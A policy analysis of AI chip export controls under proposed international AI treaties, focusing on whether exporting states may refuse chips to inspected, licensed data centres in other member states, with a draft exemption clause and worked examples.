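# National export controls on AI chips under an AI treaty, and whether they may be used against licensed facilities in other member states

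## AI chip export controls and the question a treaty raises

An export control is a national rule that requires the government's permission to send goods or technology out of the country or to transfer them from one foreign holder to another. Governments have long applied such controls to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls to AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Researchers have proposed treaties under which states would limit the largest AI training projects and monitor the computing power they use. Some versions would do this by licensing the data centres that house the chips.

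National export controls can conflict with an AI treaty's licensing system. A country might join the treaty, open its data centres to inspectors and get permission to run them, but another member might then refuse to export the chips to it. The treaty's drafters have to decide whether that refusal is lawful, and their decision affects which countries have a reason to join.

### How a control on a chip works

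The American rules reach furthest, so they are the best example. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, maintains a control list of sensitive goods, with a code for each entry. AI chips fall under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The agency first controlled these chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on the grounds that China was putting vast resources into modernising its military, partly through a strategy of fusing military and civilian industry.

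A list needs a test for what belongs on it. For AI chips the test rests mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, at peak) × (length in bits of the numbers involved)

The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts one multiply-and-add step as two operations. Multiplying by the bit length makes TPP comparable across chips and settings, because a processor performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,840. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original wording of entry 3A090 with a simpler version that set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800,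 less than a third of the H100's. It set a lower threshold for chips with high performance relative to their area.

Listed chips can still be sold, but some sales need an export licence, which is the exporting state's permission for a shipment. The application describes the goods, the buyer and the intended use. It must also give the combined TPP of all the chips, according to the text of the regulations carried in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US trade rules. For 10,000 H100s, the total is 158.4 million. The rules also set the officials' starting position. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the application unless they have a specific reason to refuse it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless they have a specific reason to grant it. In a case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way. Two controls that list the same chips can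 therefore have opposite effects.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends first on the destination. Until November 2026 the United States required one for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Other controls depend on the end user. Exporters need a licence to supply these chips, anywhere in the world, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country in US country group D:5. This rule covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany but not a German-owned company there.

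There are also end-use controls, which depend on what the chips will be used for. The 2022 rule included one for supercomputers in China. In November 2026 the agency added another for data centres anywhere that give companies from the D:5 countries or Macau remote access to more than 12 million TPP, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s. Remote access means that a customer uses chips over a network without taking possession of them.

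American rules also cover re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, because the controls would achieve little if buyers could freely resell the chips. The aim is to prevent diversion, the passing of controlled goods to a user or use that the exporting state did not authorise. Diversion is hard to police from a distance. Samar Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the controls depend on someone being able to check how a chip is used after the sale, notice when it travels through a third country, and stop a restricted customer from renting the same computing power online. The controls do not provide those abilities. Permanent inspection of a data centre might provide some of them, which is one reason the treaty question is worth asking.

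American law also applies to chips that never enter the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, and a server company can ship the finished product straight to a customer in a third country. Under US foreign direct product rules, an item made in a foreign plant comes under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant's essential equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories depend heavily on American tools and design software, so the rules have a wide scope. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened it again. That rule also added eight entries to the control list, for high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need), chipmaking equipment and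 related software, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

So a buyer may need permission from a state that is neither where the chip was made nor where it ships from. In a treaty, the "exporting member" is the party whose law controls the chips, wherever they are.

### Why a few states can control the supply

Controls like these work only where buyers cannot easily find another supplier, which is mostly the case for AI chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and then AMD, design most of the leading chips. A handful of plants can fabricate them, and the most advanced of these are in Taiwan. The plants need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines for the finest patterns. A restriction at any of these stages affects every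 stage after it. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said that its controls are meant to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them.

The United States depends on Dutch and Japanese cooperation to control chipmaking equipment. *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a 2026 bill in Congress, the Match Act, would have pressed both countries to align their rules more closely with the American ones. It also cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, as Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic makers take over. Ansari likewise says that the concentration of manufacturing that makes control possible will not last indefinitely.

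Most countries, though, depend on foreign chips. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey write in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that two countries control about ninety percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. A treaty with wide membership would have many members that host data centres but very few that can block a chip shipment. If Chinese chips become plentiful enough to export, a buyer refused by the United States could try China, which would make the American refusal less harmful, though China could refuse as well.

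### What proposed treaties would do

Most proposals for a treaty on advanced AI would regulate computing power, for practical reasons that Ansari summarises. Large training runs use so much electricity that outsiders can detect them, suppliers can deny chips to particular buyers, and regulators can count operations. Data and algorithms are harder to detect, withhold and count.

The proposals differ in ambition. One that Ansari attributes to Belfield has four parts: domestic regulation that scales with computing power, an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites), a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a US-led partnership of allies to build frontier AI. Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button", with caps on the operations a chip may perform and registries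 of who holds which chip. Some draft treaties would also gather the chips into data centres where inspectors can monitor them.

The state of the technology helps to explain that last idea. A meter inside each chip would let inspectors follow chips wherever they went, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips in use had one. Methods that work on whole buildings are much closer to ready. Electricity meters can already give a rough idea of how much computing a site does. Software that uses power draw, network traffic and similar signals to tell AI training from other work has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to hide something. For the next several years, inspectors would therefore probably have to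 inspect places more than chips. The natural unit is a licensed facility, meaning a data centre that holds a facility licence. This licence is permission to operate under the treaty, given after checks and kept under monitoring.

Limits and inspections burden the countries that accept them, and access to chips is the obvious thing to offer in return. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access to frontier AI for countries that do not produce it. Their main example is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Chips already installed abroad are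 harder to take back than models, which a supplier can turn off remotely, but the order was still an export control, and it did not exempt allies.

### One shipment between two members

Suppose A and B have both joined a treaty of this kind. A is the exporting member. A company under its jurisdiction designs the chips, and A's law applies to them even though a foreign factory makes them. B is the host member and has almost no chip industry. A data centre in B has passed its checks and holds a facility licence. Its operator orders 10,000 chips to run medical imaging models for hospitals. This is a covered purpose, meaning a use that the treaty lists as permitted and protected from export restrictions.

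The operator now needs permission from two authorities. It has the facility licence but still needs an export licence from A, because A never repealed its export controls. A's officials refuse the application. Perhaps they doubt the operator's other customers or have intelligence they will not share, or perhaps A is in an unrelated dispute with B. May A refuse the licence?

Both governments can make a reasonable case in good faith. B has let inspectors into its data centres on the understanding that compliance would bring chips. If A can refuse anyway, B has accepted inspections in return for something A can withdraw at any time. A will answer that the treaty's inspectors may be slow or make mistakes, and that A will bear the consequences if chips end up in the wrong hands.

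If the treaty does not address export controls, A can probably still refuse exports. Its controls are ordinary domestic law, and they stand unless the AI treaty or another agreement, such as a trade treaty, takes away the power to refuse. Drafters who avoid the subject because it is awkward are in effect deciding it in A's favour.

### Where governments stand

No binding AI treaty of this kind exists yet, so all of this is hypothetical. The closest equivalent among American allies is Pax Silica, a non-binding, US-led declaration on supply chains for chips, critical minerals and AI infrastructure. Seven countries signed it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), one of its aims is to draw partners towards joint projects and export controls, and a draft State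 Department letter would have told signatories that they could not also belong to conflicting initiatives. By then, Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and the rival World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026.

The United States and China have held talks on AI but have not agreed on rules. When the two governments met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation soon turned the conversation from runaway AI to export controls, according to participants quoted in the Los Angeles Times's *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI, but chip controls were "notably absent" from their summit, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). In September the two governments agreed on a regular AI Dialogue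 and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The list of outcomes in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention chips.

That silence does not mean agreement. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that his side had taken export controls that are national security issues "off the table" in the September trade talks, The Korea Times reports. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, attributed Beijing's calm to its growing confidence in its own chips, while another analyst, Paul Triolo, thought that neither government could risk being seen to concede anything. A treaty that promised its members chips would raise the subject again. But Chan told The Straits Times for *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for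 AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

If governments write such a treaty, they can answer B in three ways. They can keep national discretion, under which each state alone decides whether to allow an export and a facility licence gives its holder no claim on anyone's chips. They can add a facility exemption, which leaves A's export controls in force but forbids A to use them to withhold chips for covered purposes from licensed facilities in other member states. Or they can replace national controls between members with common rules, so that shipments are approved under shared criteria, perhaps by a shared body.

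## How a treaty could exempt licensed facilities, and the case for it

Existing drafts of AI treaties contain most of the parts of a facility exemption, but apparently nobody has published a complete one. The clause below therefore combines elements of those drafts with common practice in arms-control treaties.

The closest published text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI far better than people at every cognitive task until researchers know how to do it safely. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster of chips more powerful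 than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the host country has declared and that inspectors can enter. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the tracking and inspection under an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China.

MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft as a bilateral agreement that other nations join later, as a country like B would. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its authors call this version illustrative and say they are "not well-versed in international law".

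### What the MIRI draft does about chips

Under Article VI, sales of AI chips between members have a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking equipment have no such presumption, even between members, and need the unanimous consent of the Executive Council, which has to weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or leave the treaty. Sales of either to non-members have a presumption of denial.

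Scher and colleagues treat chips and chipmaking machines differently because AI chips typically last only a few years, so selling them has a fairly short effect on what the buyer can do, whereas a factory can make chips for many years. They worry that a country could join, build a supply chain with other members' equipment and then withdraw. The rule for outsiders also gives countries a reason to join, since only members could make and hold chips without provoking a response from other members.

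Article VI comes close to exempting licensed facilities, but it does not cover the exporting member's own law. No party may sell or transfer AI chips "except as authorized and tracked by the CTB", the technical body. This bans unauthorised sales but does not require members to permit authorised ones. The presumption of approval applies to the technical body's decisions, not to A's, so A could comply fully with Article VI and still refuse every export licence for B. The draft's articles on chips do not deal with members' own export licences, and the paper's discussion of export controls is mainly about non-members.

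The draft also lets the two founders block shipments through the treaty's own procedures. Article V requires the technical body to approve each transfer, and each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions. If A is the United States, it can also stop a shipment to B by veto, and so can China, even if it has no part in the sale.

So the MIRI draft mainly lets B own chips without facing sanctions or worse, but gives it no claim on anyone's supply. A vaguer 2023 draft, quoted in the online discussion *International treaty for global compute caps*, would have had each party promise to "collaborate in good-faith" on spreading the benefits of safe AI worldwide. One commenter thought that even this might put some countries off. The promise would give B nothing to cite if A refused an export licence.

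### The wording of an exemption

A clause that filled the gap might run like this. The numbers of days are placeholders.

1. Subject to paragraph 2, each member keeps its own export controls.
2. No member shall use those controls, or any other measure with the same effect, to withhold AI chips from a licensed facility in another member for a covered purpose.
3. The treaty's technical body grants facility licences after inspection and may revoke them.
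4. The covered purposes are those in the annex.
5. The operator shall not pass the chips on without the technical body's consent, shall accept continuous monitoring, and shall keep remote access within the limits in the annex.
6. The exporting member shall decide on an export licence within 30 days. If it does not, the operator may treat the licence as granted.
7. A member that gives the technical body evidence of a breach may suspend deliveries to the facility concerned for 30 days. The suspension continues only if the technical body confirms the breach.
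8. Paragraph 2 stops protecting a member on the day it gives notice of withdrawal. Before it leaves, that member shall hand over or permanently disable the chips.

### What A keeps and what it gives up

A state keeps any power it does not sign away, but without paragraph 1, B could argue that the treaty now governs chip exports completely and that A's controls have lapsed even for buyers with no facility licence. Few exporters would sign a text open to that reading. The treaty also needs national controls to enforce the presumption of denial for outsiders, because a technical body has no customs officers and cannot imprison smugglers. The words "subject to paragraph 2" prevent A from citing paragraph 1 every time it refuses B a licence.

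Paragraph 2 contains the exemption, without which the clause would leave export decisions to each government's discretion. The exemption has to cover more than formal refusals, because a government can also keep chips from a buyer by putting the operator on a sanctions list or by granting the licence with conditions that no data centre could meet.

The duty also has to apply as widely as A's law does, including to chips made in foreign factories. The factory's own government may have export controls too. Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most advanced chips but many states do not recognise its government. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the treaty's rules without signing, much as it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The arrangement would need to include paragraph 2, because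 otherwise a member could get round the exemption by asking Taipei to refuse exports on its behalf.

The paragraph binds only governments, so it would protect B from A's officials but not from a chip shortage. Nvidia would remain free to sell to a customer who paid more, and B's operator could have every permit it needed and still wait a year for chips. The MIRI draft would also let the Executive Council cap yearly chip production to keep members from stockpiling, and a cap would lengthen the wait.

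Paragraph 2 does not cover chipmaking equipment. If it did, members would have to help each other build chip factories, and the concern in the MIRI paper about a member leaving with a working supply chain would apply in full.

### Who decides which buildings and uses qualify

The value of paragraph 2 depends on who issues the facility licences. If B's regulator issues them, B can oblige A to supply any building B approves. If A issues them, A can refuse the facility licence instead of the export licence. The remaining option is a body that neither government controls alone.

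Under the MIRI draft, the host declares its facilities and the technical body coordinates the monitoring, but no one formally approves or licenses a site. A facility exemption needs a formal approval, because both sides have to know when A's duty begins. It also needs rules about who controls the approving body. If the United States and China kept their vetoes, a host that had quarrelled with either might never get a licence, for reasons unrelated to its data centre.

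The list of covered purposes lets A promise chips for hospitals without promising them for missile design. A treaty about dangerous AI training might not restrict military uses at all. The MIRI draft, for example, allows whatever it does not prohibit, and its prohibitions concern training and research that could lead to superintelligence. It also provides for less intrusive inspection of sensitive military sites. Without a list, an exemption would oblige A to supply a facility in B that ran targeting software, as long as the operator respected the training limits.

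Drafters could borrow the list of permitted activities in MIRI's proposed treaty. Article IV allows exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and Article VIII explicitly permits research in fields such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. But inspectors would struggle to check whether a facility keeps to such a list, because power and network readings do not show whether a model is processing X-rays or satellite photographs. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify what an existing one is doing, and they say it is unclear how hard the latter would be.

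A treaty with a purpose list would therefore have to rely on the more intrusive methods in their Article VII, under which operators declare their workloads and inspectors have some of them rerun to confirm the declarations. A hospital group with a few known programs could accept this. A commercial cloud company with thousands of customers would find it much harder and might prefer a short list of forbidden uses to a long list of permitted ones, while A would probably prefer the list of permitted uses.

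### Conditions on the chips after delivery

If the operator could resell its chips, buyers that A had refused could get them through the licensed facility. To control resale, the MIRI draft requires members to register the chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where they exist, and to update the register at least every 90 days. Members must also give 14 days' notice of any transfer, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, so an operator cannot write chips off as scrap and then sell them.

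In return for giving up its power to refuse, A gets monitoring, which supplies the checks after sale that Ansari finds missing from export controls. Under the MIRI draft, members would accept continuous checks at each declared site, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and heat. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance that the chips are doing nothing prohibited, the chips must be turned off until it can. This protects A, because otherwise an operator could obstruct the inspectors and keep computing while diplomats argued.

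Remote access poses a different problem, because renting out chips does not change the register. The notes on Article VI at If Anyone Builds It accept that customers in non-member countries might rent chips inside the treaty area, because those chips would still be monitored, and add that members could ban such rentals if necessary. This position is sensible if the main concern is a giant training run. It will not satisfy an exporter that objects to the customer, and a treaty with no limit on remote access would oblige A to supply computing power to companies it would never sell chips to.

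### Deadlines, breaches and exits

A can defeat an exemption by being slow. Its officials could accept that they must supply B and then spend a year checking the paperwork. If a chip stays useful for four years, the operator loses a quarter of its useful life. The MIRI draft requires a member in a dispute to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, but it sets no deadline for the technical body to rule on a transfer. Paragraph 6 treats A's silence as consent, so delay no longer helps A. The drawback is that an understaffed licensing office would let through unexamined shipments.

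The rule on breaches must not let A suspend deliveries on suspicion for as long as it likes, because B's supply would then depend on A's discretion again. It also must not leave suspension to the treaty's institutions alone, because A might then have to keep supplying a facility that it had caught cheating. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council decides whether a member has broken the rules, and it can order extra monitoring, make the member give up hardware or call for sanctions. But it acts by consensus, so either founder could block a finding against a friendly state.

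Paragraph 7 lets A pause deliveries if it has evidence, but A must then convince someone else. The 30-day period follows the MIRI draft, under which emergency changes made by the head of the technical body lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. The pause applies to a single facility so that the rest of B can still get chips if one operator is dishonest. The treaty's security exception determines whether A could go further by declaring that its national security required it. A loose exception would undo the other seven paragraphs.

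Without paragraph 8, B could join, stock up on chips and leave with all of them. Article XV of the MIRI draft allows a member to withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the member must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must either move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, into custody approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. MIRI acknowledges that this goes beyond anything it readily found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. Paragraph 8 also ends the exemption on the day B gives notice, so that B cannot spend its last year buying chips.

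In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich recommends a much shorter notice period of four months. Finke bases this on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty has acquired enough chips to catch up and has begun to build. Members would need time to respond, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers had analysed. Finke also argues that states prefer agreements with a plausible way out and are more likely to violate those that leave them too little sovereignty.

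The two proposals conflict. A short notice period makes joining less frightening, but four months is probably too little time to ship tens of thousands of chips abroad. The MIRI draft allows members 120 days just to find their chips and gather them in declared facilities.

Someone would also have to compensate the chips' owner, often a company that has done nothing wrong but whose government has decided to leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could centralise chips at home by using its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation. Their Article XV has no equivalent rule for a withdrawing member. Lenders would want to know who would pay before they financed a data centre in B.

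### Fifty thousand chips and one tenant

The licensed facility in B now places a larger order, for 50,000 chips with a TPP of 15,840 each, or a total TPP of 792 million. At MIRI's 2025 price for H100s, the order would cost about $1.6 billion. A US rule from January 2025, later rescinded, would have limited most countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips in total through 2027, though a country could have doubled its allowance by reaching an agreement with the US government (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

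The operator plans to rent 1,000 of the chips, or 15.84 million TPP, to a translation company based in C, a country that A distrusts. Suppose that translation is a covered purpose. The tenant would have only 2 percent of the facility's chips, but it could still reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take two years to do so. With perfect scaling, 1,000 would take about 12 days and all 50,000 would take less than six hours, so inspectors who visited once a month could miss a training run of either length.

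What A may refuse depends on the wording:

| Wording | May A refuse the 50,000 chips? | May A object to the tenant from C? |
|---|---|---|
| National discretion | Yes, for any reason its own law allows | Yes, and it may refuse the whole order because of the tenant |
| Article VI of the MIRI draft | Yes, under its own law, and a council member can also veto the transfer | Article VI gives it no ground to, if the tenant keeps to the training limits |
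| Exemption with no limit on remote access | No | No |
| Exemption that bars tenants from outside the treaty | No | Yes if C is a non-member, no if C is a member |
| Exemption with a limit of 12 million TPP for tenants from listed countries | No | Yes, for anything above 757 chips |

The figure in the last row comes from the American remote-access rule of November 2026. If a treaty adopted it and C were on the list, the tenant could have 757 chips, assuming the facility had no other customers from listed countries. The members would have to agree on the list, which might be harder than agreeing on the number.

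Barring tenants from outside the treaty is simpler to justify, because those countries have accepted no limits or inspections and should not get the treaty's benefits by renting. But this does not help A if C has joined. A may distrust C as much as before, and under an exemption it could no longer refuse exports for that reason.

If A ships 49,000 chips and holds back the 1,000 meant for the tenant, the operator can still rent the tenant 1,000 of the chips it has. Once A has shipped most of the order, only a condition on how the chips are used can keep the tenant out. A therefore loses less than it might seem by giving up the power to refuse shipments, provided that the treaty includes this condition and inspectors can enforce it. If inspectors cannot enforce it, A has given up its only protection, which was the power to refuse the whole order.

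The delivery schedule matters too. If all 50,000 chips arrive at once and the operator then rents to a forbidden tenant, A has no deliveries left to suspend. If they arrive in five batches of 10,000 and the breach comes after the first, A can still suspend the other 40,000. Drafters who want paragraph 7 to deter breaches would spread out deliveries of large orders.

### Why a host would want the promise in writing

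Supporters of guaranteed access point out that B's main return for accepting inspections and limits is a lower risk of catastrophe, which it gets even if it doesn't join, as long as the leading powers restrain themselves. To give B its own reason to sign, the treaty needs a benefit that only members receive, such as chips.

Others who work on AI treaties also take incentives seriously. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, which introduces a review of proposals made since 2023, lists incentives among the five processes the review examines, along with others such as auditing and verification. The bargain behind nuclear inspections likewise offered countries help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology in return for restraint on weapons.

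The argument for the exemption also concerns timing. B has to admit inspectors and declare its sites before the chips arrive, and it cannot undo that afterwards, while A delivers later, one shipment at a time. If A can refuse export licences, B would get chips by staying on good terms with A, which it could do without a treaty. A host that had fully complied with the treaty could then be cut off because of how it voted at the United Nations.

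American policy over the past two years gives B reason to worry. The January 2025 rule gave most countries a fixed allowance through 2027, but the government withdrew it long before then. In March 2026, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the United States was moving towards tiered reviews of chip exports while promoting complete American technology packages abroad. In November it changed the licensing rules again. A data centre operator who planned a three-year project around any of these would have had to start over. The order that made Anthropic switch off its two strongest models in June was more abrupt. The interruption was short, but international customers had no say in when it ended. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the government exempted certain trusted partners later that month and that the more widely used model returned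 to international customers on 1 July.

Supporters of this view also think A gains from the promise. If a facility licence brings a dependable supply of chips, the threat of revoking it gives operators a reason to cooperate with inspectors. That threat is weak if A might refuse the chips anyway. A country that can buy chips legally for an inspected building also has less reason to buy smuggled chips for a hidden one.

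The United States already gives the United Arab Emirates access to AI chips in return for supervision. After the two governments met in March 2026, the United States reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The Emirati company G42 has built a special regulated environment to meet that condition. This supports the idea that governments will accept supervision and restraint in return for chips, but it also weakens the case for an exemption, because the two governments reached their bargain without a treaty and the United States kept its power to refuse. The Emirates are a rich and strategically placed customer, though, and poorer countries could not expect the same terms.

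Scher and colleagues rely less on chips as a reward for joining. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state through its influence, with access to AI infrastructure as an encouragement and sanctions where needed. If they are right, members would join even without the exemption. The exemption would matter much more if the coalition were smaller or the two leaders were not working together, which is closer to the present situation.

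A could still break its promise under an exemption. A government determined to cut B off can violate the treaty or leave it, and Finke expects reputation to be the main thing holding great powers to such an agreement. But the exemption would let B call a refused licence a breach, which it could not truthfully do under national discretion, and take the refusal to the treaty's dispute process. A would then have to explain itself in front of countries whose cooperation it wants. How much this would deter A depends on how much it cares about those countries.

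### Chips that outlast membership

Exporters can object that chips keep working after a country leaves the treaty. If A ships 50,000 chips to B and B withdraws two years later, A will have equipped a country that the treaty no longer limits. Under national discretion, A could have refused to ship them if it had doubts about B.

One reply is that chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, which is MIRI's own reason for treating them more generously than factories. Another is the exit rule, which would require B to give up its chips before it left. Supporters can also point out that an ordinary export licence does not bring chips back either. Once A has approved a sale under its own law and the chips have arrived, A can refuse spare parts and future orders, but the chips stay in B without inspectors. An exemption with monitoring and a duty to hand chips back therefore leaves A better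 off than the exports it approves today.

These replies work against a country that follows the treaty's rules for withdrawal. They are weaker against one that expels the inspectors and starts training the same afternoon, since a training run using the whole facility could pass MIRI's limit before midnight. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions that followed did not stop it. They also concede that allowing chips to exist at all shortens the time a defector would need. They accept the risk because monitored chips are useful and because they hope strong verification and the will to enforce the rules would be enough.

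Technology might close some of the gap. Scher and colleagues mention chips with hardware locks that need regular approval from several countries, so a departing member's chips would stop if the others withheld approval. They also suggest placing key facilities in third countries, which could seize them. Locks bring back the problem the exemption was meant to solve, because whoever can switch off B's chips has more power over B than an exporter who can only refuse the next shipment. Requiring several countries to agree before the chips stop would reduce that danger if B trusted at least one of them. Finke, who cautiously assumes that no such mechanism exists, expects little material force to keep the great powers in the treaty.

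Until the locks exist, A most needs to limit how many chips would be in B if B stopped cooperating. A treaty could do that by setting a ceiling for each host, which would rise as the host built up a record of clean inspections. The United States set national ceilings in its January 2025 rule and later withdrew them, both times acting alone. Under a treaty, B could rely on being allowed chips up to its ceiling, and A would have B's commitment not to exceed it.

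## The case for leaving export decisions to each member

The draft clause protects A with monitoring, a ceiling on chips and a duty to hand the chips back, but each of these works only if B or the inspectors do what they promised. If each member decides its own exports, A need not rely on either, because it can refuse to ship. Such a treaty could still limit training runs and provide for inspections of data centres. It would either contain no duty to sell or explicitly leave the decision to each member.

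### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose the technical body licenses a facility and the operator passes its chips to the army of member state A's main rival. The inspectors would be embarrassed, but A might one day face weapons that those chips helped to design. Defenders of national discretion conclude that A should make the export decision. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reasoned similarly about the bill now known as the AI Overwatch Act, which his committee advanced by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. He wanted controls on AI chips to resemble those on foreign sales of military equipment, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

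The argument is strong when the risk is diversion to a rival's army, but much weaker for the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. If a facility in B trained a system that nobody could control, every country would suffer, including B, so A would have no special claim to judge the risk.

A also bears little of the cost of a wrong refusal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shipment is worth $0.5 billion to A and $1 billion to B, and that diversion would cost A $20 billion. A breaks even when the chance of diversion is 2.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 20) and will refuse if it thinks the chance is higher. If B's gain counts too, the sale is worth making at any chance up to 7.5 percent (1.5 ÷ 20). Between 2.5 and 7.5 percent, A will refuse sales that would leave the two countries better off overall. A defender of national control can accept this arithmetic and reply that no government is obliged to risk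 its own security for another's benefit. Nobody can estimate the harm or the probability very well, so it matters a good deal who makes the estimates.

### Evidence that A cannot show

A's doubts about an operator may come from an informant or an intercepted call. If A has to justify those doubts to the technical body, it may lose the source. Under the MIRI draft, the council above that body would include China.

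A current American case shows the sort of risk that a site inspection could miss. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to the Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. One of its former top executives is a suspected Chinese intelligence source. Megaspeed says it follows the law. Inspectors could count the chips in such a company's racks without learning anything about its executives' contacts. The count would still help to detect diversion, the alleged offence, because a register of serial numbers would reveal missing chips whoever ran the firm.

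When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intends to refuse an export licence, it must notify the applicant, but under its *Denial of license applications* it gives specific reasons only as far as national security and foreign policy allow. Paragraph 7 of the draft clause would therefore require the US government to show foreign officials evidence it can lawfully withhold from an American applicant such as Nvidia.

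The argument's weakness is that B cannot tell whether a refusal rests on good secret evidence or on none. Officials who want to refuse for some other reason have a strong incentive to cite intelligence. A defender can answer that an unjustified refusal delays a data centre, while an exposed informant may be killed. That is a reason to let A refuse first and defend its decision later, but not to excuse A from ever defending it.

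### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments already coordinate export controls while letting each state decide its own exports. The 42-state Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. It succeeded CoCom, a committee of 17 states that coordinated controls against the Soviet bloc until March 1994 and allowed one member to veto another's exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), makes every decision to transfer or refuse an item "the sole responsibility of each Participating State".

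Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on two lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use goods. Each state then controls the listed items under its own law and issues its own licences. When a state refuses to sell one of the more sensitive dual-use items to a country outside the Arrangement, it tells the other members, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. For ordinary dual-use items, it reports its refusals in aggregate twice a year. These notices do not oblige other members to refuse sales.

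Suppose that A refuses a buyer in an outside country on 1 March and notifies the other members by 30 April. On 1 June another member, D, approves an essentially identical sale. Because A's refusal was within the past three years, D must notify the other members by 31 July, but it does not have to justify its decision, and the sale goes ahead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that CoCom had a rule against undercutting another member's refusal and that the Arrangement has none. A therefore keeps control of its own exports but has to accept that other members may sell what it refuses to.

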